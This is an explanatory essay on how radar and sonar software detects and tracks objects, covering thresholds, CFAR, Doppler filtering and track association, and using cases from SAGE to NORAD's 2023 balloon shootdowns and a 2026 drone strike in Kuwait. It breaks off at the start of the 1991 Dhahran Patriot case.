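# Radar and sonar software and the operators who cannot check it

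## What radar and sonar measure, and what operators see

Radar uses radio waves to locate objects in air and space. Sonar uses sound to locate objects under water, where radio waves die out within a short distance. Air traffic controllers, ships' officers, air-defence crews and submarine hunters depend on one or the other, but in most modern installations they do not observe the waves directly. Software identifies the parts of the signal that probably came from an object, estimates the object's position and motion, and draws a symbol on a screen. The operator acts on the symbol and usually has no practical way to check it against the signal.

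### Range, speed and direction

A radar sends out a short pulse of radio energy and then listens. If the pulse meets an aircraft, a small part of the energy comes back, and engineers call this the return, or echo. The delay between pulse and return gives the distance. Since the pulse has to travel out and back, the range is half the distance it covers:

range = (wave speed × delay) ÷ 2

Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km per second, so a radar echo that returns after one millisecond came from an object 150 km away. Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 m per second, so a sonar delay of one second means the object is about 750 m away. An echo from a submarine 15 km away takes 20 seconds to arrive.

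Even range, the simplest of these measurements, depends on an assumption about which pulse produced the echo, because a radar sends many pulses a second. David Casteel was an American officer who maintained radars and computers for SAGE, the air-defence network that the United States built in the 1950s. His *Recollections of the SAGE System* describes a search radar that sent 333 pulses per second. That left three milliseconds to listen between pulses, enough time for an echo to return from up to 450 km away. An echo from further away arrives after the next pulse has gone out, and equipment that measures from the latest pulse will place the object much too close.

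Radar and sonar can measure an object's speed from the Doppler shift. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency, and waves from a receding object at a slightly lower one. For objects much slower than the wave itself, the shift is 2 × speed × transmitted frequency ÷ wave speed. Casteel's radar worked at around 225 million cycles per second, so an aircraft approaching it at 250 m per second would shift the return by about 375 cycles per second. That is less than two parts in a million, which only circuitry can detect. A submarine closing at 5 m per second shifts a sonar pulse of 5,000 cycles per second by about 33 cycles per second, which a practised listener can hear. The shift measures only motion toward or away from the sensor, so an aircraft flying straight across the beam produces none at any speed. Radar designers use the Doppler shift mainly to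 separate moving aircraft from clutter, the unwanted returns from things such as ground, waves or rain.

A conventional search radar finds direction with a rotating antenna that concentrates the energy into a beam. An object's bearing is the direction the antenna was pointing when the return came in. Casteel recalls that at the SAGE radar sites, an optical wheel divided each twelve-second turn into 4,096 steps. Each step spans about 600 m at a range of 400 km. Sonar more often uses an array of hydrophones (underwater microphones). Sound from one side reaches the nearer hydrophones first, and a calculation called beamforming turns these small differences in arrival time into a bearing.

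All of this describes active sensing, in which the equipment sends out its own pulse. Passive sonar sends no pulse and listens for the noise of engines, propellers and pumps. This avoids giving away the listener's position, but without an echo delay to time, passive sonar can measure bearing and frequency but not, directly, range. Similarly, when an enemy aircraft jams a radar by transmitting noise, the radar may obtain the jammer's bearing but not its distance. Casteel remembers programmers trying to recover the jammer's position by finding where the bearings from several sites crossed, though he did not know how well it worked.

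### From the raw trace to the computed symbol

The first radar operators watched an oscilloscope. A bright line across the tube represented time, and a return appeared on it as a spike among the smaller, flickering spikes of electrical noise. The plan position indicator came next. It is a round screen on which a radial line turns in step with the antenna, and each return leaves a glowing blip, forming a map with the radar at its centre. Sonar operators wore headphones and heard the outgoing ping, its long reverberation and sometimes an echo.

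These displays already converted radio waves, which nobody can sense, into something visible. But they showed nearly the whole received signal, and the operator did the detecting. Rain tended to appear as a soft smear and a ship as a hard blip. A distant aircraft might show on one turn of the antenna and vanish on the next. An experienced operator could weigh all this before reporting a position.

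Somebody else then had to write the position down. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *CIC Combat Information Center Yesterday Today* describes the earliest American shipboard plotting rooms as having neither plotting tables nor plan position indicators. By the end of the Second World War, larger ships had a combat information centre, where sailors passed positions by voice and marked them in grease pencil. Graf (1964), in *Case Study of the Development of the Naval Tactical Data System*, explains that the American navy gave this up because aircraft and missiles had passed three times the speed of sound, and attackers could come in such numbers that a room working by voice would not have a usable picture in time to act.

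The air force built SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) to address the same difficulty on land. Jacobs (1986), in *The SAGE Air Defense System*, records that a prototype on Cape Cod tracked 48 aircraft, that the first full centre opened in July 1958, and that the network was complete in 1963. According to Everett, Zraket and Bennington in *Sage*, a single "direction center" had a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, links to more than a hundred other installations, and over a hundred officers and airmen, most of them at consoles. The computer converted data from many radars to one frame of reference. Casteel puts the load at up to 16 radars, each reporting as many as 500 points every twelve seconds, a rate no wartime plotting room could have handled.

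To make this possible, the equipment discarded most of the signal at the radar site. Casteel explains that a machine divided the listening time after each pulse into about a thousand blocks, each a quarter of a mile deep. It stored the results of the last several pulses on a rotating magnetic drum and compared them, block by block, to find where an echo began and ended as the beam swept past. Then it computed the middle of the echo and sent its range and bearing to the direction center. The telephone channels that Everett and colleagues describe carried 1,300 pulses a second, too few for the raw signal, which at a thousand blocks for each of 333 radar pulses a second came to about 333,000 values a second.

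The echo reappeared as a dot on the direction center's screen. The console showed the dots from the last seven turns of the antenna together, so an aircraft appeared as a moving trail. An operator who saw a trail pointed a light gun at the newest dot and gave it a track number. A track is a series of detections that software has joined and treats as one moving object. Dots from the most recent turn were brighter than the others. On older screens, brightness had followed the strength of the echo. In SAGE it showed a dot's age instead, so a strong echo looked the same as a faint one that had barely qualified.

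Technicians at the radar site also used a cruder method to keep ground clutter out of the system. They coloured over the bad patches of a monitoring screen with an amber marker, and the light sensor above the screen, which responded only to blue, could not detect anything beneath the ink. When the patches had to move, they wiped the screen clean with alcohol. At Casteel's site in Oregon, much of the central area was always masked this way before a better radar arrived. An aircraft crossing that area produced no dot from that radar. Unless another radar covered the same air, operators at the distant direction center saw an empty patch of screen that looked the same as clear sky.

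Everett and colleagues present the reduction as a benefit, and they are largely right, because no one could have used everything the radars produced. They describe "filtered displays" tailored to each operator's job, and consider the computer's ability to summarise as important as its ability to store the whole picture. People still had to recognise certain patterns, identify aircraft and commit weapons. An operator could call up either tracks or radar data on his screen, but the radar data were the dots. A machine perhaps hundreds of kilometres away had already selected which echoes to report before anyone at a console could look.

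The navy's system gave operators more direct access to the raw signal. Commander Irvin McNally, who conceived the Naval Tactical Data System in 1955 after touring SAGE sites, asked for consoles that would lay computed symbols over the ordinary radar picture. Boslaugh, in *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, reports that McNally wanted each ship to handle 1,000 tracks, a figure the navy later cut to 250. At first, operators would still find blips by eye and send the coordinates to the computer, which would keep the tracks, work out course and speed, rank the threats and recommend a weapon. The system also took in positions from sonar. Its designers meant it to assist judgement, not replace it, but many senior officers did not believe this. Boslaugh writes that they thought they would be taking battle orders from a robot, and that some openly promised to stop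 the project. The project went ahead, and three ships had the equipment by September 1961.

McNally's console best illustrates the difference between a raw display, which shows the received signal with little processing, and a synthetic display, which shows computed symbols. With one laid over the other, an operator could notice that a symbol had drifted away from its blip, or that a blip had no symbol. Operators could not make that comparison with one radar in the same programme, the SPS-33, which sent no raw video to any screen. Boslaugh describes it in *Testing the Naval Tactical Data System*. The navy chose it for the carrier *Enterprise* and the cruiser *Long Beach*. It had flat, fixed antennas and steered its beam electronically. A computer repeatedly aimed the beam at each target's expected position and stored the results as numbers, so the navy had to add synthetic displays to make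 the radar useful. A companion radar, the SPS-32, still supplied an ordinary picture for finding targets at long range.

Civil equipment made the same change somewhat later. From 1969, merchant ships could carry radars that automatically tracked other vessels and computed how close each would pass. Ships' officers had previously worked this out with pencil and ruler on a plotting sheet.

### The chain from echo to decision

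All these systems work in the same stages. Detection is the decision that a signal is strong enough to count as an object. Tracking joins successive detections into one moving object and estimates its course and speed. Identification attaches a label. In SAGE, for example, operators compared each new track with the flight plans on file and called it friendly if one matched. Display shows a person the result, along with whatever else the designers chose to include. Decision is what the person then does, such as turning the ship, clearing an aircraft to descend or firing a missile. Each stage relies on the output of the one before, so mistakes can carry forward. A false alarm, which is a detection where no object of interest exists, can become a track, acquire a label and reach the commander as a symbol that looks as definite as any other. A miss, which is an object of interest that the software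 does not report, doesn't appear on a synthetic display at all, so nobody looking at the display has anything to question.

### Why an operator cannot check a reading

When people say that an operator "cannot check" such a system, they may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

One obstacle is that the signal lies outside human senses, as it does in every radar and much sonar. A screen or loudspeaker can make it perceptible, and generations of operators learned to read the result. The obstacle becomes serious when the useful evidence exists only after heavy computation. A person cannot usefully inspect the raw signal for a frequency shift of two parts in a million, or for an echo that emerges only when a machine combines many pulses.

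Lack of time is a separate problem. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers 400 km in about seven and a half minutes, and more than 10 km during one turn of a SAGE radar. A skilled operator looking at the raw picture might be able to examine one doubtful track in that time, but he could not examine fifty. The evidence exists and a person could judge it given more time, as an investigator with a recording may do the following week.

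The remaining difficulty is that operators have no independent view of the object. The aircraft is beyond the horizon or in cloud, the submarine is under water, and the operator sits in a room without windows. A raw display does not solve this, because it shows the same sensor's signal in another form. A second sensor or a person who goes to look might. In SAGE, if a track matched no flight plan, the air force could send up an interceptor so that its pilot could identify the aircraft by eye. This gave the operators ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what was there, but it required a flight and took many minutes.

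The three often occur together, but not always. In clear weather, an officer on a merchant ship can look out and compare the vessel he sees with its symbol on the radar. In fog he can't make this comparison, but he may still have plenty of time.

Operators can usually check at least part of what the software tells them. An operator at one of McNally's consoles could look at the blip under the symbol. A SAGE operator could go back only as far as the dots, and SPS-33 operators saw only numbers. Many sonar operators can still listen through headphones. What an operator could check also varied between symbols on a single screen, because the navy's system shared tracks between ships by radio. The operator could call up the raw return for a symbol from the ship's own radar, but had only the computed track for a symbol from another ship's radar, because the raw return stayed on that ship.

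## How software decides that an echo is real

A radar receiver's own electronics constantly generate random noise, and the echo from a distant aircraft can be weaker than that noise. Before a symbol can appear on a screen, software has to divide the received signal into cells, each covering one short step of range in one direction, and decide whether each cell contains an echo. The SAGE radar that Casteel maintained produced about four million values on each turn of its antenna. Neighbouring pulses overlap on the same patch of sky, so the number of separate decisions was smaller. A million cells per scan is a realistic round number.

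### Drawing the echo out of the noise

The software starts with matched filtering, which compares the received signal with a copy of the transmitted pulse. It lines up the copy with the signal at one delay, multiplies the two sample by sample, and adds up the products. Then it shifts the copy by one sample and repeats. Over pure noise, the products are negative about as often as positive and mostly cancel. When the copy lines up exactly with an echo, the echo's products are all positive and the sum peaks.

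Suppose the pulse lasts for 100 samples and the echo has a tenth of the noise's power. Adding 100 matching products multiplies the echo's amplitude by 100 and therefore its power by 10,000. The noise adds up at random, so its power grows only by a factor of 100. The ratio of echo power to noise power therefore rises from 0.1 to 10. No other linear filter does better against noise that is equally strong at all frequencies. An operator looking at the unfiltered signal would see no trace of this echo, so they would have nothing to compare with the software's result.

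The height of the peak depends on the echo's total energy, not on how the pulse spreads that energy over time. Designers therefore like long, patterned pulses, which carry plenty of energy but still produce a narrow peak. One classic pattern, a Barker code, has 13 segments, some of them inverted. When the copy lines up with the echo, the sum is 13, and at any other position it is never more than 1. A large ship's echo is therefore surrounded by minor peaks with 1/169 of the main peak's power. These peaks can hide a small boat close to the ship if the boat's echo is weaker still.

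### Where to put the threshold

After filtering, the software measures the power in each cell and compares it with a threshold. Anything above the threshold is a detection. For ordinary receiver noise, the chance that noise alone exceeds a threshold of T times its average power is:

false-alarm probability = e^(−T)

A threshold of 13.8 times the average noise gives a false-alarm probability of one in a million, so a scan of a million cells will contain about one false alarm on average. About 37% of scans will have none, and about 26% will have two or more.

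Real echoes vary as well. Reflections from an aircraft's nose, wings and engines reinforce or cancel one another as it turns slightly, so its echo may be strong on one scan and faint on the next. In a standard model of this fluctuation, which engineers name after the radar theorist Peter Swerling, an echo that averages S times the noise exceeds the threshold with this probability:

detection probability = e^(−T ÷ (1 + S))

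Engineers state such ratios in decibels, where 10 dB is a ratio of 10 and 20 dB is a ratio of 100. Together, the two formulas describe the trade-off between false alarms and misses.

| False-alarm probability per cell | Threshold, as a multiple of average noise | False alarms per million cells | Chance of detecting an aircraft at 20 dB | Chance of detecting an aircraft at 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
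| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

The choice of threshold matters a great deal for a weak echo but hardly at all for a strong one, and both could come from the same aircraft. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft's echo drops from 20 dB to 10 dB when the aircraft is about 1.8 times as far away.

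In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out a rule that, applied to radar and sonar, catches the most real echoes for a chosen false-alarm probability. The software computes the ratio of how likely the measurement would be with an echo present to how likely it would be with noise alone, and reports a detection when the ratio is high enough. For the noise and echoes described here, the ratio rises with power, so the software only has to check whether the power exceeds a threshold.

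Designers could instead set the threshold by weighing the consequences of a miss against those of a false alarm, but they would need to know how likely a given cell is to contain an aircraft. They seldom know that, and a peacetime estimate would be wrong as soon as a war began. Neyman and Pearson's result doesn't require this probability, but someone must still choose the false-alarm probability, based on how many false alarms the operators and the later software can handle. They usually make this choice long before any operator uses the system.

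The beam usually hits an aircraft with several pulses as it sweeps past, so the software can improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed echoes by requiring a signal to cross the threshold on more than one pulse. If noise crosses a low threshold on one pulse in a thousand, it will do so on at least three pulses out of five only about once in a hundred million attempts. An echo with a 70% chance of crossing on each pulse, independently of the others, still passes this test 84% of the time. SAGE's magnetic drum worked in a similar way.

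### A threshold that follows the noise

All of this assumes that the software uses the correct average noise level, but that level changes with the weather, the receiver's temperature and interference. If the average noise doubles and the threshold stays the same, the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the operator gets a thousand false alarms per scan instead of one.

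The usual remedy is constant-false-alarm-rate detection, or CFAR. In its simplest form, cell-averaging CFAR, the software tests one cell at a time. It skips the cells immediately on either side, in case part of the same echo has spilled into them, and uses the next few in each direction as reference cells. It averages their power and multiplies the average by a fixed number to get the threshold for the cell under test. It then does the same for the next cell.

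The multiplier follows from the same noise model as before. With N reference cells, let k be the multiplier divided by N. A false alarm occurs when noise in the tested cell exceeds k times the sum of the reference values. The reference values are themselves random, and averaging over their variation gives:

false-alarm probability P = 1 ÷ (1 + k)^N

multiplier = N × k = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, k is 1.371 and the multiplier is about 21.9. It has to be higher than the 13.8 that was enough when the noise was known, because an average of only 16 values will sometimes be too low. The higher multiplier also makes the software miss more echoes. To find the chance of detecting a fluctuating echo, one replaces k with k ÷ (1 + S). For an aircraft at 20 dB the result is 0.81, compared with 0.87 for a threshold based on the true noise.

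A second aircraft in one of the reference cells makes the first much harder to detect. Suppose the second aircraft's echo is equally strong on average and fluctuates independently. At its average strength, it raises the noise estimate about sevenfold and the threshold to around 159 times the true noise, well above the first aircraft's average echo of about 100 times. The second echo is sometimes faint, so the radar can still detect the first aircraft, but the probability falls from 0.81 to 0.34.

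The first aircraft is also in the second's reference cells, so it raises the threshold for the second in the same way. The software can report an aircraft only if its echo is at least 1.37 times as strong as the other's. Both echoes cannot meet this condition at once, so this detector will never report the two aircraft on the same scan. It will report one on about 69% of scans and neither on the other 31%. An operator would probably see two bright blips side by side on a raw display. A synthetic display would show one symbol or none, with no sign that the threshold had gone up.

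The edge of a rainstorm causes both false alarms and missed detections. Suppose rain returns ten times the power of the noise, and the tested cell is just inside the rain, with half of its reference cells in clear air. The estimate is then too low, and the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to about one in 2,800. Just outside the rain, the estimate is too high, and the chance of detecting the 20 dB aircraft drops to about 0.32. The false-alarm rate stays constant only while the reference cells resemble the cell under test. Sea clutter is also difficult to handle because individual waves can return sharp spikes much more often than the noise model predicts.

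Engineers have developed several variants for these cases. One averages the reference values on each side of the tested cell and uses the higher average, which reduces false alarms at the edge of rain but doesn't help detect two aircraft flying together. Using the lower average helps with the two aircraft, as long as there is nothing strong on the other side, but lets through more false alarms at the edge of rain. A third variant sorts the reference values by size and uses, for example, the twelfth of sixteen, so that one or two strong objects can't raise the threshold much, but it estimates plain noise a little less accurately. No variant is best in every situation, and an operator who doesn't know which one is running can't predict where it will fail.

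CFAR also removes a warning that older equipment gave by accident. If a jammer raises the noise a hundredfold, a radar with a fixed threshold fills its screen with false alarms, and the operator knows at once that something is wrong. A CFAR detector raises its threshold to match the noise, so false alarms stay at about one per scan. The aircraft whose echo was 20 dB above the noise is now only level with it, and the software will detect it on roughly one scan in 4,000. Unless the equipment also displays the noise level, the operator sees a nearly empty screen and no sign of the jamming.

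### Filters that remove slow objects

A higher threshold keeps ground and rain echoes off the screen but also hides weak echoes from aircraft in the same place. Software can be more selective by using the Doppler shift, which distinguishes most aircraft from stationary hillsides by their motion.

The simplest Doppler filter subtracts each pulse's returns from those of the pulse before. A hillside sends back the same wave each time, so its echo cancels out. An aircraft moves between pulses, so its echo arrives at a different point in the wave's cycle, and the subtraction leaves a remainder that depends on the aircraft's speed. With the frequency and pulse rate of Casteel's radar, the remainder would be strongest for an object approaching at about 111 m per second. An object approaching at 10 m per second would leave only 2% as much power.

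The method has a second gap at about 222 m per second, or 800 km/h. At that speed the object advances half a wavelength between pulses, which shortens the round trip by a whole wavelength, so its echo cancels as completely as the hillside's. Designers can make radar detect objects at these "blind speeds" by varying the interval between pulses. This doesn't help with slow objects, whose echoes resemble the ground's.

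Civil radar had the same need. In 1974 the Federal Aviation Administration convened a study group, which wanted the next American airport radar to detect a small aircraft 40 nautical miles away despite rain, ground clutter, echoes bent back to earth by unusual air layers, and "angels", the trade term for returns from birds, insects and apparently clear air. By then engineers were moving to processors that sort returns into several speed bands and give each band its own threshold. Karp's *MTD-II Summary Report* (1981) describes one such processor, the Moving Target Detector from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Trials at the agency's test centre in New Jersey had shown that it could supply good aircraft data continuously in ground and weather clutter.

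Echoes from aircraft flying straight across the beam fall into the same Doppler band as echoes from the ground. A processor can store a map of the clutter in this band and report an aircraft where its echo exceeds the stored value. This may be easy over open water but impossible over a city.

Some systems also apply a speed gate, which deletes returns from objects moving slower than a chosen speed, even if the echo is strong enough to pass the threshold.

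### The balloon of 2023

In late January and early February 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon about 60 m tall drifted across Alaska, western Canada and the United States. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Over the next eight days, fighters shot down three much smaller objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. Nobody in charge could remember anything like it, and reporters asked why so many objects had suddenly appeared.

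General Glen VanHerck commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian organisation that watches the continent's airspace. At a briefing on 12 February 2023, he explained that radars filter by speed, using settings his staff call velocity gates, and can also filter by altitude (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). A radar that showed everything from zero speed upward would display far more information. NORAD had adjusted some of the gates after the balloon, and he thought it was finding more objects because of this and greater alertness.

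Five days later, his Canadian deputy, Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, told the Standing Committee on National Defence (*Evidence*, 2023) that NORAD had reviewed its recorded data and lowered the filter so that the radars would report slower objects with weaker echoes. He thought the change had probably made the later detections possible, but said it would also produce more false contacts, for example from birds or possibly from dust in the wind.

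NORAD detected the big balloon, so the filter had not hidden it. VanHerck said his command was tracking it before it entered American or Canadian airspace (The Washington Times, 2023). Venable (2024), in *NORAD's Surveillance Capabilities and Responsiveness Are Sound*, adds that intelligence agencies had told NORAD about the balloon a day before its Alaskan radars picked it up on 28 January, so the operators knew what to look for. Venable was writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and wanted to show that the politicians had failed rather than the radars, but he and VanHerck agree that NORAD detected the balloon.

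VanHerck acknowledged that NORAD had missed a number of earlier balloons, in remarks reported by Good Morning America (2023). Speed gates may explain those misses, but so may weak echoes or gaps in coverage, and Pelletier told the committee that there were also gaps along the big balloon's route. The officers' accounts support the narrower claim that after NORAD changed a setting, objects appeared that the old setting would probably have removed.

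The old setting had a practical purpose. Retired Major General Scott Clancy, who had served in the Canadian air force, explained in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm operators, so they filter out whatever does not fit the threats they expect. NORAD expected bombers and cruise missiles, which fly faster than the wind. According to Venable, controllers can change the gates at their consoles, which gives them more control over detection than most operators have. But a controller needs some reason to open a gate, and the returns that a closed gate filters out never reach the screen.

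The last of the small objects also shows what it takes to follow up on a doubtful detection. According to the Department of Defense transcript, NORAD's radars picked it up on the afternoon of 11 February, about 70 miles north of the American border. Fighters searched in the fading light and found nothing. The radar operators then lost the track, and civil controllers had never had one, so NORAD called it an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, probably the same object, and the next day a fighter shot it down over Lake Huron. Pelletier told the committee that the first missile missed and the fighter needed a second. By the time he spoke, the Coast Guard had stopped searching for the wreckage, so NORAD may never learn what its radars had found. VanHerck also recalled that fighters had gone up over the years to investigate radar tracks and could not match them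 to anything. Some of those tracks may have been birds or weather, and there were others that nobody could explain.

### Stopped vehicles and car radar

Unlike a radar on the ground, a car's radar is moving, so signs, bridges, parked cars and drain covers all approach it at the car's own speed, as does a truck stopped in the lane ahead. A radar that measures height poorly can't easily distinguish the truck from a sign above the road, and a car that braked for every sign would be dangerous. Vehicles moving with the traffic stand out by their Doppler shift. Designers therefore have good reason to give echoes from stationary objects less weight, or to wait for a camera to confirm them.

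The most often cited crash of this kind happened in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018. *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), an accident brief by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs it from the car's recorded data. A Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged was following another vehicle at 34 km/h. Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid a fire truck parked across the lane. The Tesla's cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated toward its set speed of 129 km/h. It detected the stationary truck 0.49 seconds before impact, when the gap was less than 7 m, and sounded a warning. The car hit the truck at 50 km/h, but nobody was hurt.

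The automatic emergency braking never activated. Tesla told the investigators that the braking required the radar and the camera to agree, and that an unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent classification. The camera data were not available. The brief does not say that the radar filtered out the truck, and the late detection may equally have come from the camera, the classification, or the short time the truck was in view. It does establish that systems across the industry had difficulty with stationary vehicles. Several models did badly in tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP in which they approached a stopped vehicle, even when no other vehicle had been blocking the view. Tesla's manual warned of the same weakness, especially above 80 km/h, though this car was travelling much more slowly.

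Requiring two sensors to agree has the same effect as raising a threshold. It prevents braking for a false detection by one sensor, but it also causes a miss when only one sensor detects a real object. The driver could have caught this miss by looking through the windscreen, but he told investigators that he never saw the truck.

### The drone at Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. A heavily redacted version of the Army's review became public in December 2026. According to the review, the drone "had not been detected by radar or other defensive measures" and no alarm sounded before the impact (ABC News, *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, KJLH).

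The Associated Press also obtained the report. According to its account in The Straits Times, *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the soldiers had been in bunkers since seven that morning. At about 9.38 they heard over the loudspeakers that it was safe to come out, so they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later.

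Neither account gives a cause for the miss. A person familiar with the findings told the Washington Post that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically onto the building (News, *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses*, 2026). If so, the angle of the dive alone might explain the miss, because ordinary search radars do not cover the sky directly overhead. The airport radar that the American study group specified in 1974, for instance, had to cover only the sky between 0.3 and 30 degrees above the horizon. But the echo could also have been too weak, or a filter could have removed it, and nothing published so far favours any one of these explanations.

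A suitable radar may not have been covering the port at all. The Army's report says that all American bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones, but one soldier told the investigators that he knew of no air defence at the port. The Associated Press had reported earlier that the only cover came from a Patriot missile battery some distance away, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones. The Army's report also says that American and allied forces intercepted most of the missiles and drones that Iran launched, so the defences as a whole must have detected most of them.

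In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Officials first suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for a returning American drone. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* describes the military's initial assessment, which found instead that the radar had probably missed the drone because it flew so low. Radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the ground hides whatever is below the horizon. If that assessment is right, no echo reached the receiver at Tower 22, and a lower threshold or a wider speed gate would have made no difference.

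## How software joins detections into moving tracks

Each turn of the antenna gives the software a new list of detected positions, but the list doesn't show which object produced which echo. Some entries are false alarms, and some aircraft are missing. SAGE operators started each track by hand, but modern software usually starts and maintains tracks itself. It predicts where each object should be by now, draws a region around that position, chooses a detection inside the region and uses it to correct the track.

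### Prediction and correction

Suppose a radar turns once every four seconds, and its software is following an aircraft along a straight line. On the last turn, the software estimated that the aircraft was 400 m past a fixed point and moving at 150 m per second, so the aircraft should now be at 1,000 m. This prediction is uncertain because the old estimate was slightly wrong and the aircraft may have changed speed since. Engineers express the uncertainty as a variance, the square of the typical error. If the old estimate had a variance of 80 and four seconds of possible speed changes add 320, the prediction has a variance of 400, or a typical error of 20 m.

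The radar now reports a detection at 1,040 m. Its measurements have a variance of 100, or a typical error of 10 m. The usual way to combine the two figures is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It moves the estimate from the prediction toward the measurement by a fraction called the gain:

gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance) = 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8

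new estimate = 1,000 + 0.8 × (1,040 − 1,000) = 1,032 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 400 = 80

The new estimate is slightly more accurate than the radar's measurement alone, and the software can repeat the cycle on the next turn. The software draws the aircraft's symbol at 1,032 m, a position the radar did not report.

A full Kalman filter estimates speed and direction along with position, so a detection ahead of the prediction also raises the estimated speed. (Passive sonar software has to infer range from how the bearing changes.) Designers decide how much variance to add for possible manoeuvres. If they assume very steady flight, the prediction's variance might be 25, which lowers the gain to 0.2. The same detection would then move the estimate by only 8 m. The symbol would move smoothly across the screen but lag behind an aircraft that turned.

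Before making any correction, the software must check whether the detection could have come from this aircraft. The prediction and the measurement both contain errors, so the variance of the gap between them is 400 + 100 = 500, and a typical gap is about 22 m. Designers often accept gaps of up to three times the typical size, here about 67 m either side of the prediction. This region is called the gate, and the detection at 1,040 m is well inside it. If the assumptions hold, the aircraft's own detection falls inside the gate 99.7% of the time.

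The assumptions fail when an aircraft manoeuvres harder than the designers allowed for. If it accelerates at 10 m per second squared, it will be 80 m beyond its predicted position after four seconds, and its detection will probably fall outside the gate. The software then treats the aircraft as missing, although the radar has detected it.

When the software finds nothing in the gate, it normally keeps moving the symbol along the predicted path for a few turns, which engineers call coasting. The predicted position becomes less certain with each missed turn, so the software widens the gate, in this example to 86 m after one miss and 101 m after two. A wider gate makes the software more likely to find the aircraft again, but it also lets in more false alarms and more echoes from neighbouring aircraft. Unless the display marks coasting tracks, the operator can't tell whether a symbol is based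 on a fresh echo or only on a prediction.

### When objects are close together

Choosing which detection belongs to which track is called data association. It is easy when aircraft are far apart, because each gate contains at most one plausible detection. Suppose instead that the software predicts aircraft A at 1,000 m and aircraft B at 1,060 m, and the radar reports detections at 1,035 m and 1,095 m. The closest pair is B and the detection at 1,035 m, which are 25 m apart. If the software matches them first, A has no detection left in its gate and starts to coast, and the detection at 1,095 m begins a new track. The screen would then show three aircraft instead of two. Better software compares complete sets of matches. It would match A to the detection at 1,035 m and B to the one at 1,095 m, because both gaps are then a plausible 35 m and no track or detection is left unmatched.

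Ten aircraft and ten detections can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, although gates rule out most of them. Some software keeps several possible pairings until later detections make one more likely. This helps in crowded airspace, but the possibilities multiply with each turn of the antenna, so the software has to discard most of them early.

No method of pairing can recover a detection the radar never made. If two aircraft fly close enough together, their echoes merge into one, and the detector described in the previous section may also suppress one of the pair. The software assigns the only detection to one track, and the other track coasts until the software deletes it. The operator sees two symbols become one, as if an aircraft had landed or left.

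When two aircraft converge, merge on the radar and then separate, the software may attach each track to the wrong aircraft. The aircraft may have crossed paths, or each may have turned away from the other. A filter that assumes straight flight will treat either case as a crossing. If the aircraft actually turned away, their tracks will be swapped, along with any flight numbers or other labels attached to them. Both symbols continue to move smoothly, so nothing on the screen looks wrong.

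Software can also split one object into two tracks. A large ship may return separate echoes from its bow and stern. Two radars that share data will place the same aircraft in different positions if one of them is slightly misaligned. An error of one degree at 100 km shifts the aircraft's reported position sideways by about 1.7 km, far outside an ordinary gate, so the software may report a second aircraft flying beside the real one.

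### Why software withholds some tracks

If the software started a track from every unmatched detection, the operator would see a new symbol for almost every false alarm. Suppose a radar checks a million cells on each turn and produces 100 false alarms, and a new track's gate covers 50 cells. The chance that another false alarm falls in the gate on the next turn is about 0.005. If the software waits for detections on three turns in a row before starting a track, it will create a false track about once in 400 turns, or once every 27 minutes at four seconds per turn.

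Real objects also have to pass this test. If the radar detects an aircraft on 70% of turns, it needs more than six turns on average, or about 25 seconds, to record three detections in a row. Designers often use a looser rule, such as three detections in five turns. With any such rule, the software has evidence of an object for some time before it confirms a track.

Until a track is confirmed, some displays hide it and others show it with a different symbol. A system may also show a detection to the operator but exclude it from automatic warnings. There is good reason to be stricter about warnings, because a collision warning has to predict where both objects are going, and an error in speed makes the predicted position less accurate with every second of prediction.

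Vehicles parked close together are particularly hard to track. Suppose two trucks stand 15 m apart and the radar merges them into one target. If the target's apparent centre jumps from one truck to the other within a second, it seems to move at 54 km/h, although both trucks are standing still. If the software issued warnings based on such motion, trucks waiting beside a runway would set off the alarm repeatedly, and controllers would soon start ignoring it. If the software ignores the motion, it may have no usable track when one of the trucks does pull out.

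### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot missiles was protecting the nearby air base but never engaged the Scud. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated. In GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), its staff traced the failure to a gate in the wrong place. (The Patriot's mistakes in 2003, when it shot down friendly aircraft, began with how it labelled them.)

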